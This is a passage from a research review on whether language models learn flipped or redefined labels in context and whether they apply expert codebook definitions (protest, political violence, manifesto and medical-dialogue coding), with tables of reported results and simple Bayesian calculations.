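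More training can restore a model's ability to follow flipped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning models on tasks that used arbitrary symbols in place of label names. Afterwards the models followed flipped labels about as well as models that had only been pretrained, or better, although the fine-tuning had included no flipped labels. A model's resistance to a new label meaning therefore depends on its training as well as its size.

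Kossen and colleagues dispute the claim that small models ignore flipped labels. They tested Falcon, LLaMA and LLaMA-2 models with 7 to 70 billion weights and gave them as many demonstrations as the context window allowed. On most tasks they could do at all, the models, including the small ones, learned to predict the flipped labels better than chance. But they stayed less confident than with ordinary labels, spreading their probabilities more evenly, and this gap stopped shrinking well before the window was full. On film reviews the gap was about a third as large for the biggest LLaMA-2 model as for the smallest, but on news topics it was larger for the biggest model. The models learned the labels "A" and "B" equally easily whichever class each stood for, more slowly than the real labels but faster than the flipped ones.

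Kossen and colleagues also tried telling the models that the labels were flipped, with a sentence such as "negative means positive and positive means negative" before the demonstrations. At best, this helped when there were few demonstrations and made no difference when there were many. They concluded that label meanings from pretraining have a lasting effect that none of their prompts could overcome. None of their models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has since become routine.

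### An override rate that can only be zero

Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, repeated the flipped-label test on eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights, using eight tasks and up to eight demonstrations. The paper's conclusion is that models of this size cannot flip their labels. Its headline evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero in every condition. The rate is the share of texts, under flipped demonstrations, for which

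prediction = true label **and** prediction = flipped label

A single prediction can't match both the true label and the flipped label, because when one is "positive" the other is "negative". On a measure that requires both matches, a model that had learned the flip perfectly would score zero, and so would a model that ignored the flip or answered at random.

Krishna Kumar's accuracy figures are more useful. With two labels, and with unrecognisable answers left out, every answer that misses the true label matches the flipped one, so the share of answers that follow the flip is 100% minus the accuracy. The table shows this share for SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews.

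| Model | Follows flip, 1 demonstration | 2 | 4 | 8 | Accuracy with 8 correct demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 22% | 17% | 34% | 63% | 92% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 13% | 24% | 31% | 53% | 93% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 13% | 13% | 19% | 39% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 22% | 35% | 48% | 94% |
| Gemma-3-4B, instruction-tuned | 13% | 12% | 15% | 18% | 91% |
| Gemma-3-12B, instruction-tuned | 10% | 15% | 27% | 37% | 93% |

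After eight demonstrations with flipped labels, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct follows the flip on about 53% of items, close to the 50% expected from random guessing. But the share had risen from 13% and was still rising when the experiment stopped. The demonstrations also conflicted with the instruction at the start of each prompt, which told the model to classify the sentiment as POS or NEG and didn't mention a reversal, so a model that gave the true label was following that instruction.

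The result on news topics is better evidence for Krishna Kumar's view, because Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lost much of the old label mapping without learning the new one. The demonstrations moved each of the four topic labels one place along, so world news was labelled "sports" and sports was labelled "business". After eight demonstrations, the model gave the true label for 44% of articles, the shifted label for 21%, and one of the other two for 35%.

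Label priors seem easier to override where they were poor to begin with, at least on some tasks. With no demonstrations, the base Llama model got only 41% of the hate-speech items right. Eight correct demonstrations raised that to 75%, and after eight demonstrations with flipped labels, the model gave the flipped label on 65% of items. But on pairs of Quora questions, where the model has to decide whether the two mean the same thing, the instruction-tuned version also started at 41% and gave the flipped label on only 28%. The flipped demonstrations raised its accuracy on the true labels to 72%, presumably because they made the task clearer despite their wrong labels.

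*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) is further evidence against the claim that small models cannot learn flipped labels. It reports that small models of several designs, including some without attention, learned them on tasks such as hate-speech detection and improved with more examples.

There is also a reason to expect the curves in the table to go on rising. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat each demonstration as evidence for the new behaviour over the old one. In simplified form, with N demonstrations,

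log odds of the new behaviour = log prior odds + c × N<sup>1−α</sup>

where c is the strength of the evidence and α, between 0 and 1, makes each further demonstration count for a little less. Converted into a probability, this gives an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, climbs fastest near 50% and then levels off. They fitted it mainly to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the models in the table. On tasks where the model had to answer like a particular kind of person, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data.

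In Krishna Kumar's data, the odds against the flip for that same model fell from about 6.5 to 1 after one demonstration to roughly even after eight. If the same S-curve applies to flipped labels, learning is fastest at around eight demonstrations, so eight is a poor place to stop. The fit suggests that a model that seems unable to learn flipped labels may only need more demonstrations. It doesn't show that the model is strictly a Bayesian learner, because a model can produce a curve of the right shape and still fail the consistency tests that Falck and colleagues ran.

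### Copying the labels on show

Small models are much quicker to pick up which words can appear as answers. Liu tested six base models with 0.8 to 8 billion weights on simple choices such as dog or cat, using prompts like "barks, fetches sticks: dog". When all eight demonstrations had the same label and the correct answer was the other one, accuracy was 12% or lower in every model. With a balanced mix of labels, it was 51 to 86%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 42% with seven "cat" labels and one "dog" to 0% with eight "cat" labels.

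Liu then used nonsense words as labels. When every label was "foo", the models answered "foo" with more than 92% probability. When the labels came from a set of five ("foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb"), those five words together received 42 to 67% of the probability, and "dog" received less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a model treats the labels in the prompt as the complete list of permitted answers and retrieves one of them. In Liu's view, this contradicts the Bayesian account of Xie and colleagues, because a Bayesian learner would treat five nonsense words as uninformative and fall back on "dog".

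That depends on which tasks the learner considers. Liu accepts that eight identical labels are good evidence for a task whose answer never changes. Varied nonsense labels are the same kind of evidence for a task whose answers are arbitrary words. Suppose a learner weighs two tasks, "name the animal" and "write a word from some arbitrary list", and at first thinks the animal task is a million times more likely. Suppose it also expects one label in a hundred to be a stray word if the task is naming animals. Eight stray words in a row then have a probability of 0.01<sup>8</sup>, or 10<sup>−16</sup>, under the animal task, while the learner expects stray words under the other task. The odds go from a million to one in favour of the animal task to ten billion to one against it. A learner that infers the set of answers from the demonstrations would therefore abandon "dog" too.

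The 0.2% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the correct label may be that unlikely even without demonstrations. Liu tested three of the models with no demonstrations on a four-way version of the task, which added bird and fish. They gave the correct animal a probability of 0.2% or less, though it was still the most likely of the four labels at least 80% of the time. If the two-way prompts behave the same way, the nonsense labels left the probability of "dog" low rather than reducing it, whereas balanced correct labels raised it to between 33 and 82%.

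The same experiment includes a better test of whether models treat the demonstrated labels as the only permitted answers. Liu left "dog" out of the demonstrations, which used only "cat", "bird" and "fish". Pythia-1B then almost never answered "dog", but Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B gave it 35% and 41% probability and got 44% and 46% of the dog items right. These two models had evidently inferred something like "the answer is an animal" rather than a fixed list of permitted words.

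Liu also argues that a model can't be computing a Bayesian answer if it works out "dog" in its middle layers and then overrides it. But the Bayesian formula averages over the predictions of every candidate task, so a network that implements it has to work out the animal-naming answer somewhere before giving it almost no weight. The effect of demonstration order is a stronger objection to the Bayesian account. One correctly labelled example raised accuracy from 0 to 100% when it came last, but had no effect when it came first. Like the tests by Falck and colleagues, this is evidence against Bayesian accounts in which the order of examples doesn't matter.

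Liu's and Krishna Kumar's results are consistent if we distinguish learning which labels to use from learning what they mean. Eight examples are enough to make a small model write "foo" almost every time, because it only has to copy the word that fills the slot. Flipping the labels keeps the same set but changes which texts go with which label, and eight examples get an 8-billion-weight model about halfway there. Small models copy the labels they see more readily than they relearn what a label means. A model tested on a codebook can therefore start using an invented category name right away without having learned the category.

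In Liu's tests, the copying did not weaken with scale up to 8 billion weights, and the largest model, Qwen3-8B, lost the most accuracy to identical labels. The copying may weaken in larger models. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes tests on two sizes of the open model OLMo3, using prompts whose demonstrations all share one answer that is wrong for the test question. The 7-billion-weight model mostly repeated the shared answer. The 32-billion-weight model did the actual task more often, though this ability could suddenly break down between one point in pretraining and another. Formatting also matters, as Liu found that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct lost only 18 points to identical labels when the prompt used the chat format the model was trained on. Software that fills a prompt with the stored examples most similar to a new text could still easily fetch eight with the same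 label, so Liu suggests putting a correctly labelled example of a different category last.

### Redefining a word in plain language

A codebook defines its labels explicitly, so a more relevant test may be one where the prompt defines a word. In *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026) told Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to read one word as if it were another, for 870 ordered pairs drawn from 30 common words. For example, they told it to read "letter" as "mouse", then gave it the unfinished sentence "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all pairs, the probability of the redefined word ("letter" in this example) rose from 0 to 59% and that of the ordinary word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%, a larger effect from one sentence of definition than several flipped demonstrations usually have.

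The new meaning was fragile, though. Goworek and Dubossarsky placed an unexplained sentence between the instruction and the question. If that sentence used "mouse" in the normal way, as in "The mouse eats crumbs", the model went back to preferring "mouse". If it used "letter" where "mouse" belonged, the redefinition held. In a classification prompt, the text to be labelled also comes between the definitions and the answer, so a news report that uses "riot" in its everyday sense might weaken the codebook's definition of "riot". This is a conjecture from an experiment on single words with one mid-sized model, but it would be easy to test.

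Larger models are generally better at following instructions that conflict with the usual aim of a task. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) tested instruction-tuned Qwen models of several sizes with such instructions on familiar tasks, including sentiment classification. Small models could do the ordinary task but routinely ignored the unusual instruction. Larger models followed it more often, though not on every task. A model that ignores the instruction still looks accurate if the researcher scores it against the ordinary labels. Similarly, a model can ignore a codebook's definitions and still get most of the labels right if the categories mostly agree with everyday usage.

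When a written rule and the examples disagree, models differ widely in which they follow. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave models an instruction, such as answering in a particular language, and followed it with up to 50 scripted replies that broke it. Across 13 models and 16 instructions, the average rate of following the instruction ranged from 1% to 99%, and it had little to do with how well a model scored on standard tests of ability. So a codebook with one mislabelled example could be harmless with one model and damaging with another.

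Nobody appears to have published a flipped-label or meaningless-label test on a frontier model from 2025 or 2026. The largest models tested are PaLM and its contemporaries, from 2022, and the recent studies use small open models. Kossen and colleagues suspected in 2023 that a more capable model, told about a flip, might reverse its answers perfectly. Today's best models very probably can, since swapping two words is a simple instruction. But an expert's category usually differs from the everyday one on a few texts rather than reversing it. If the two meanings differ on one text in ten, eight demonstrations chosen at random have a 43% chance of including none that shows the difference, and so giving the model no evidence that the label has a new meaning.

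## Do models follow the definitions in an expert codebook?

Researchers usually want a model to apply several pages of definitions, not to reverse a label or read "letter" as "mouse". Halterman and Keith tested whether small open models can apply three real codebooks from political science. Their paper, *Codebook LLMs*, appeared online in 2025 and in the 2026 volume of *Political Analysis*, with the same models as the preprint.

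### Three codebooks and seven tests

The Crowd Counting Consortium's codebook (CCC) has 8 categories of protest event, including "rally", "march" and "demonstration", and BFRS has 12 categories of political violence. The Manifesto Project's coders assign each sentence or part-sentence of a party's election manifesto to one of 142 categories, such as support for education. The median CCC story is 437 words, but the median Manifesto fragment is only 16, so Halterman and Keith also showed the model the fragment before it. They couldn't obtain the newspaper articles behind BFRS, so they used the original coders' short summaries, which probably made the task easier.

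The four models were Mistral-7B, Mistral-NeMo-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B, all small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. Halterman and Keith ran seven behavioural tests on them. In each test, they either changed the prompt in a way that has a known effect on the right answer or asked a question that the codebook answers. They used BFRS for all seven tests, but ran the last three on only Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

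| Test | What the model has to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Legal labels | Answer only with labels from the codebook | Good, except OLMo-7B |
| Definition recovery | Name the category when given its definition word for word | Good, except OLMo-7B |
| Codebook examples | Label the codebook's own examples correctly | Good, except OLMo-7B |
| Category order | Give the same answers when the categories come in a different order | Every model changed some answers |
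| Exclusion rule | Apply an arbitrary new exception, and only when it is in the codebook | Poor |
| Generic labels | Classify texts when the labels are "LABEL_1", "LABEL_2" and so on | Worse than with the real names |
| Swapped labels | Follow the definitions when each has another category's name | Worse than with the real names |

The first three tests require only matching one piece of text with another. Three of the four models could do this, so their later failures are not simply due to an inability to find an entry in a long prompt. Halterman and Keith dropped the fourth, OLMo-7B, because it did so badly.

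The exclusion test uses a rule that no model could have learned in pretraining. Halterman and Keith add a line to a category's entry saying that the category "does not apply if the document discusses elephants", and they add a sentence such as "We support elephants" to the text. For the gunfight between two student federations, which BFRS codes as a riot, this gives four versions of the prompt, with or without the rule and with or without the elephant sentence. The model should answer "riot" in every version except the one with both additions. A model that ignores the exclusion rules can still get the other three right, so they measure how often all four answers are correct.

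Some of the failures on this test were ordinary labelling mistakes. A model that mislabels the story even when elephants aren't mentioned cannot get all four versions right, and Mistral-7B labelled only about half of the original BFRS stories correctly. But real exclusion rules, such as the one that keeps clashes with police out of the BFRS riots, work the same way as the elephant rule. A model that can't apply an exclusion when the label otherwise fits will get them wrong.

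The two label tests separate a category's name from its definition. With generic labels, a model that relied only on the definitions would be just as accurate. With swapped labels, the definition of a riot might appear under the name "TERRORISM", which would then be the right answer for the student gunfight. Both models scored lower on both tests than with the original codebook, so some of their accuracy came from the names.

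### Scores before and after fine-tuning

The table shows weighted F1 on held-out texts, with the codebooks in Halterman and Keith's format. The second column is the score of a rule that always picks the most common category.

| Codebook | Most common category | Llama-8B, zero-shot | Mistral-7B, zero-shot | Llama-8B, fine-tuned | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC, 8 categories | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
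| BFRS, 12 categories | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Manifesto, 142 categories | 0.03 | 0.19 | 0.15 | Ran out of memory | 0.38 |

Halterman and Keith had hoped for scores above 0.7, but no zero-shot score reached that. The best was 0.65 on CCC, where calling every event a protest would already score 0.51. With the CCC codebook in its original format, the two models scored 0.48 and 0.51, no better than that baseline. On the Manifesto data, Mistral-7B got an F1 of zero on 24 of the 51 categories for which Halterman and Keith list a score.

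Mistral-7B found only 33% of the riots in BFRS, although 83% of the stories it called riots were riots under the codebook. A model using the everyday meaning of "riot" would produce this pattern, because BFRS counts some events that few people would call riots. The scores don't show which riots the model missed, though, so this is only a plausible explanation.

One of Mistral-7B's errors shows the influence of a label's name more directly. BFRS reserves "attack on state" for attacks on Pakistan by another country's armed forces. Mistral-7B gave this label to a Taliban attack on an army picket, which is an attack on the state in ordinary English, even though its explanation correctly described the attackers as non-state. The reference label, a guerrilla attack on government forces, is also doubtful, because the story describes heavy gunfire answered with artillery, and the codebook classifies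 gun battles between soldiers and militants as conventional attacks.

Mistral-7B also mislabeled a South African party's promise of more financial support for university students from poor families. The reference label was "EDUCATION_POSITIVE", but the model answered "WELFARE_POSITIVE (or EDUCATION_POSITIVE" and added that the choice depended on the manifesto's focus. The codebook's welfare entry includes the sentence "This category excludes education." For a CCC story with the word "rally" in its first sentence, the model chose "RALLY", although Halterman and Keith considered the event clearly a demonstration under the codebook. They concluded that the model was using shortcuts and not really reading the codebooks.

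They also read small samples of Mistral-7B's answers by hand. Of 62 Manifesto answers, 45% broke the output instructions by giving several labels or inventing one. None of the 24 BFRS answers did, but half contained a mistake of meaning or reasoning.

Halterman and Keith tested which parts of the codebook mattered by removing them from the BFRS prompt and rerunning Mistral-7B. The model scored 0.53 with the full prompt and 0.42 without the closing reminder to write only the label, which contains no definitions. It scored 0.20 with only the label names and their short definitions, and 0.29 with the label names alone.

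A bare list of names therefore worked better than the same list with definitions. This is weaker evidence against using definitions than it seems, because neither prompt included the reminder about output. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave the same model the BFRS label names with an instruction to return only a label, and it scored 0.45, compared with 0.55 with the full codebook. So the codebook helped this model, at least when the prompt also made clear what an answer should look like.

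Fine-tuning improved the scores on BFRS and the Manifesto data far more. Each training example consisted of the codebook, a text and the correct label. To save memory, Halterman and Keith stored the model's weights at low precision and trained only a set of additional weights, about 0.5% of the number in the model. On BFRS, fine-tuning on 20,978 examples took about seven hours on one graphics card and raised Mistral-7B's score from 0.53 to 0.82.

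Every training prompt included the codebook, so the models might have learned to read codebooks in general. Halterman and Keith tested this on codebooks not used in training and got poor results, even from models trained on more than one codebook. They interpret this as overfitting. A model can learn how one project's coders label texts without learning to apply a written definition.

### What accuracy leaves open

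How well a model can score without reading the codebook depends on how often the everyday meanings and the codebook's lead to different labels. If that happens on a share d of the texts, then

accuracy = (1 − d) × accuracy where the meanings agree + d × accuracy where they differ

If d is 10%, a model that ignores the codebook and applies the everyday meaning perfectly is 90% accurate. A model that applies the codebook's definitions with a 10% error rate on every kind of text is also 90% accurate. Where the two meanings differ, the first model gets every text wrong and the second gets 90% right. Because those texts are few, overall accuracy is a poor measure of performance on them.

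CCC seems to be a case like this. Mishra and colleagues found that Mistral-7B scored an F1 of 0.665 with only the label names and 0.658 with the full codebook. Llama-3.3-70B, which has about ten times as many weights, scored 0.664 and 0.652. The definitions may match what the models already understood by "march" and "rally", or the models may have ignored them, and we can't tell which from F1 alone. The codebook made more difference on BFRS, where it raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 0.59 to 0.70.

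A close match between a model's own concept and the researcher's can also raise accuracy directly. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied nine models, the largest being DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion weights, on datasets that define toxic comments differently. They asked each model to explain in its own words what makes content toxic, then measured how similar its explanation was to each dataset's definition. Models whose explanations were closer to a dataset's definition tended to label that dataset more accurately, with a correlation of 0.41 across 54 pairs of model and dataset after adjusting for differences between datasets. Models that had memorised the texts better, by three different measures, showed no such advantage.

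Accuracy can also stay nearly the same while many individual answers change. He, Brandt and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Codebooks Are Not Enough*, tested four models of 7 to 9 billion weights on PLOVER, a scheme for coding political events that builds on CAMEO. Its 15 main categories depend on details such as whether an action has happened yet. Announcing a hunger strike counts as a threat, holding one as a protest, and ending one as yielding. A detailed codebook raised average macro F1 from 0.457 with label names alone to 0.633. But reversing the order of the entries changed 21% of the models' answers on 312 texts. Accuracy only moved from 61.9% to 62.5%, because the gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

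### Definitions under the wrong label

Researchers can test whether a model uses a definition by attaching it to the wrong label, so that the label's name and the definition lead to different answers. *Can Large Language Models Follow Concept Annotation Guidelines?* (Fonseca and Cohen, 2023) used this test. Models sorted 500 sentences from chemistry papers by their role, such as background or methods, and 540 sentences from company reports by the kind of capital they describe, such as human or natural. Some prompts had correct definitions and others had none. Some used invented label names such as "Snizzlewump". In the counterfactual prompts, every label had another label's definition.

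Removing the correct definitions reduced accuracy by an average of 3.7% for the chemistry sentences and 8.2% for the financial ones. Fonseca and Cohen also tested counterfactual definitions but still scored the answers against the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the definitions would do worse. Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Falcon-180B did about as well as before, while the accuracy of Llama-2-70B, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fell. Some of that drop could come from confusion about the task instead of following the definitions, and Fonseca and Cohen describe the larger models' ability to follow counterfactual definitions as limited.

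Only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 identified a task with nonsensical labels as unsolvable. Falcon was the largest open model in the test, so size alone didn't explain which models could follow the definitions. Fonseca and Cohen suspected that reinforcement learning from human feedback mattered more, because the Llama-2 chat models had been trained with it and Falcon hadn't.

Models may be less sensitive to a small change in a definition than to a swap. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4 on e-SNLI, a natural language inference dataset. When the definitions flatly contradicted the labels, GPT-4 declined to answer. When they were only slightly wrong, for example defining "entailment" as a conclusion that is possibly rather than necessarily true, GPT-4 scored 0.83, the same as with the correct definitions, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.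 If it had applied the looser wording, it should have called many more pairs entailments and scored lower. On a hate-speech dataset, slightly wrong definitions did lower the score, from 0.44 to 0.36.

Mishra and colleagues extended Halterman and Keith's swapped-label test on the same three datasets, with 49 of the Manifesto categories. They moved every codebook entry to a different label and checked whether the model chose the label that now had the matching definition or the label that had it originally. The table shows the percentage of answers that matched each label, for 200 texts per dataset. The remaining answers matched neither.

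| Model | CCC: moved definition / original label | BFRS: moved definition / original label | Manifesto: moved definition / original label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 17.5 / 29.0 | 4.0 / 8.5 | 2.5 / 18.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.5 / 56.0 | 6.0 / 15.5 | 3.0 / 28.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 28.0 / 45.5 | 18.0 / 32.5 | 7.0 / 31.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 24.5 / 57.0 | 24.5 / 45.0 | 0.0 / 49.5 |

On every dataset, every model kept the original label more often than it followed the moved definition. Llama-3.3-70B followed the definitions more often than the smaller models on BFRS, but it never did so in 200 attempts on the Manifesto sentences. The results for Mistral-7B held when Mishra and colleagues used 1,000 texts per dataset and ten different rearrangements, though how often it followed the definitions varied considerably between rearrangements, particularly on BFRS.

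This test probably makes the models look worse than they are. The BFRS entries mention each other by name, and Mishra and colleagues moved them without changing their text. For example, the riot entry still assigned clashes with police to "violent political demonstration", whatever its new label was. A human coder given this codebook might reasonably assume a printing error and keep using the original labels. He and colleagues had a similar problem with their own swapped prompts, which still contained some of the old names. They also point out that they didn't give the altered codebooks to human coders.

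Placeholder labels are a fairer test because they have no everyday meaning to compete with the definition. In He and colleagues' experiment, F1 with placeholders was 0.57 for a short codebook and 0.52 for the detailed one, but only 0.15 for demonstrations without full definitions. With swapped names, F1 was between 0.06 and 0.19 in every set-up. So these models could benefit considerably from a definition when the label name was uninformative, though some of the old names left in the prompts may have helped. They mostly failed to use the definition when it conflicted with the usual meaning of a familiar name.

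Mishra and colleagues also tested how fine-tuning affects this preference. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on each of the three datasets and gave them the rearranged codebooks again. After fine-tuning, the models gave the original label more often in all six cases, by 5 to 29 percentage points. They followed the moved definitions reliably more often in only one case, by 2 points. Their scores with the ordinary codebook also improved. These results help to explain why Halterman and Keith's fine-tuned models did so well on BFRS and so badly on unfamiliar codebooks.

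Demonstrations could change the models' answers where definitions alone couldn't. In a further test, Mishra and colleagues gave Mistral-7B the labelled texts most similar to the one it had to classify. When they moved the definitions but kept the demonstrations' original labels, the model's F1 against the new labels was about 0.02. When they also changed the demonstrations' labels to match, F1 rose to between 0.49 and 0.70, depending on the dataset. A researcher who revises a definition but leaves old examples in the prompt may therefore get labels that follow the old version.

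Models seem to respond better to a change in what an entry covers than to the less usual change of moving the entry to another label. *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026) audits the BFRS codebook with a Llama and a Gemma model. Both models made the same errors with the original codebook, which suggests a common cause, such as the wording of the entries or the reference labels. The researchers rewrote the entry for "other", and then the one for "assassination" as well. Each time, the results on 573 texts changed in the direction they had predicted.

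None of these tests included a frontier model from 2026. GPT-5.5 drafted the codebooks for *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), but that paper is about whether model labels can replace human ones, not whether a model has applied the definition. A current model would probably pass the elephant test, but it is less clear whether it would distinguish the Manifesto Project's 142 categories by their definitions when the names suggest something else.

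A model's reported confidence doesn't reveal that it has been given the wrong definition. Casanova and colleagues asked models to label comments for toxicity using a definition from a different dataset. For example, they gave a hate-speech definition that requires an attack on someone's identity, when coders had labelled the comments under a broader rule. The models' answers shifted systematically towards the wrong definition, so they were using it to some extent, but their reported confidence did not fall. Correct instructions, examples or automatically improved prompts fixed only 34.8% of the errors the models had made when the prompt gave just the name of the task, and the errors they had been most confident about were the hardest to correct.

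## Why are fine distinctions harder to convey than broad ones?

A prompt that asks whether a film review is favourable needs little explanation, because the model learned that distinction in pretraining. A fine-grained label usually matches some familiar category on most texts and differs from it on a few, and those few contain nearly everything the model has to learn. A prompt can easily leave them out, or describe them in words that only a trained coder knows how to apply.

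### Too few examples at the boundary

Suppose a model starts by giving a 95% probability to the everyday meaning of "riot" and 5% to the BFRS meaning. In the everyday meaning, any crowd that turns violent is a riot, but in the BFRS meaning, a violent clash between a crowd and the police is a violent political demonstration instead.

The prompt then includes the mob that beat up police outside a gambling den, labelled as a violent political demonstration. Suppose this label has a probability of 90% under the BFRS meaning and 10% under the everyday one. If the model follows Bayes' rule, each example of this kind multiplies the odds in favour of the BFRS meaning by nine:

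odds after n boundary examples = (5 / 95) × 9<sup>n</sup>

One such example raises the probability of the BFRS meaning from 5% to 32%, two raise it to 81%, and three to 97%. A story about a fight between two student federations, labelled "riot", doesn't change the probability, because that label is equally likely under both meanings. Even a hundred similar stories would leave it at 5%.

The two meanings agree on most stories, as they do on the student fight. If they disagree on one text in ten, eight random demonstrations have a 43% chance of containing no boundary cases, a 38% chance of containing exactly one, and a 19% chance of containing two or more, enough to take the BFRS meaning to 81%. A researcher who picks at random needs 29 demonstrations for an 80% chance of including at least two boundary cases.

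The figures of 95% and nine are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the 95%. If the initial odds were ten times worse, the model would need only about one more boundary example. It matters more whether the prompt contains any boundary examples at all. The flipped-label tests were easier than an expert's category in this respect, because every flipped demonstration contradicts the old meaning.

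Real models would probably need more than two or three boundary examples. Falck and colleagues found that models' predictions depart from Bayes' rule, and in the curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, each additional example has slightly less effect than the one before.

The examples may also fit more than one specialist meaning. The gambling-den story fits both "a state force took part" and "the crowd had a grievance against the authorities". If each rule starts with a probability of 2.5%, three stories like this one raise their combined probability to 97%, or about 49% each. More stories of the same kind can't show which rule is intended. The prompt needs a case that the two rules label differently, such as a clash between police and a crowd that has no quarrel with the authorities.

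Every pair of neighbouring categories needs its own boundary cases. The 12 BFRS categories form 66 pairs, and the Manifesto Project's 142 categories form 10,011. Most of those pairs are easy to tell apart, but a few demonstrations can't cover even a small share of them.

### Rare categories next to common ones

In qualitative research, deductive coding means sorting material with a codebook fixed in advance, usually from a theory. The codes that matter most to the theory are often the rarest. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding*, using conversations in which Chinese medical students practised taking a patient's history from a simulated patient played by ChatGPT. Over five weeks, 210 students produced 77,420 usable turns of dialogue.

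Two medical experts labelled the turns with a 12-category codebook on which trained coders had reached a kappa of 0.95 or higher. Four categories account for 92.6% of the turns. The other eight, which include those that show how a student is reasoning, each account for less than 3%.

Li and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and similar small language models as classifiers on labelled dialogue. They compared these classifiers with larger models that received the codebook in a prompt, without fine-tuning. The table shows the kappa between each model and the experts. For the "reweighted" column, they retrained BERT so that errors on rare categories counted more and examples from those categories appeared more often.

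| Category (share of turns) | BERT | BERT, reweighted | DeepSeek-V3.1, prompted | GPT-4o, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine background question (54.2%) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Question about details of a symptom (21.8%) | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Logical question about related symptoms (8.5%) | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Chitchat or reassurance (8.1%) | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
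| Summary that integrates the findings | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Question based on a hypothesis about the disease | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Follow-up to a significant answer | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.35 |
| Vague question | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Check of what the patient said | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| Simple restatement | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.19 |
| Repeated question | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
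| Off-topic remark | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.11 |

Both prompted models scored 0.25 or lower on six of the eight rare categories. A smaller model, Qwen3-8B, scored zero on four of them. Ordinary BERT did no better on the rarest ones, but reweighting raised its scores to between 0.18 and 0.46 on the four categories where it had scored zero, with almost no loss on the common categories.

BERT struggles with rare categories because it saw few examples of them in training. The prompted models were not trained on this dataset, so rarity must affect them in another way. Suppose a model correctly labels 80% of the texts in a category and wrongly puts 5% of all other texts in it. If the category makes up half of the texts, kappa is 0.75. If it makes up 1%, kappa is 0.22, and 86% of the texts the model puts in the category belong elsewhere. To get the same kappa, the model must therefore separate a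 rare category from other texts much more accurately than a common one.

The rare categories also resemble the common ones. The codebook's example of a hypothesis-based question is whether the pain gets worse when the patient climbs stairs, and its example of a question about symptom details is what triggered the chest pain that day. Both are about what brings on the pain. They differ in whether the student is testing an idea about its cause, which the wording hardly shows.

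Li and colleagues tested how much the common categories interfere by giving GPT-4o 1,000 turns from the rare categories and a prompt that defined only a reduced list of categories, with one example of each. Kappa rose from 0.15 to 0.55 for hypothesis-based questions and from 0.11 to 0.56 for vague ones. It barely changed for repeated questions (0.16) and fell from 0.50 to 0.29 for integrating summaries. Some of the gains come from the change of sample, because the rare categories were no longer rare.

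In the simplest format tested, the model judged each of 500 turns against the 12 categories one at a time, answering yes or no after seeing only that category's definition, examples and key features. GPT-4o scored 0.41 on hypothesis-based questions, but 0.15 or lower on five other rare categories. When GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini wrongly answered yes, they often did so for one of the three broad question types at the top of the table. They assigned the broader, related code and missed the finer one, most clearly with hypothesis-based questions.

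If exactly one of the 12 categories is right for each turn, the models said "yes" far too often in the yes-or-no test. About 60% of their answers were "no", when 11 of every 12, or 92%, should have been. Li and colleagues instead interpret the 60% as a possible bias towards "no". The yes-or-no format may have encouraged the extra "yes" answers. A question about climbing stairs does fit the definition of a question about symptom details, and a prompt with only that definition doesn't show that a narrower category should take precedence.

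Overlap with other categories can make a category hard to label even when it is common. A second codebook sorts questions that students asked a chatbot while revising essays in English. DeepSeek-V3.1 reached a kappa of 0.93 on requests for an example, which have an obvious marker, although there were only seven of them. No model scored above 0.44 on the most common type, questions that ask for an evaluation or advice, which had 163 cases. The models confused these with direct requests, indirect requests and requests for confirmation.

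Overlap between categories doesn't fully explain the difficulty. Li and colleagues converted sample questions into embeddings, vectors that represent a text's meaning, and found that the medical categories lay close together, with an average similarity of 0.857 on a scale where 1 means the same direction. They give no figure for unrelated questions to compare this with. The same method showed good separation between four coarser categories in the essay data, yet the highest kappa for any of them was 0.73.

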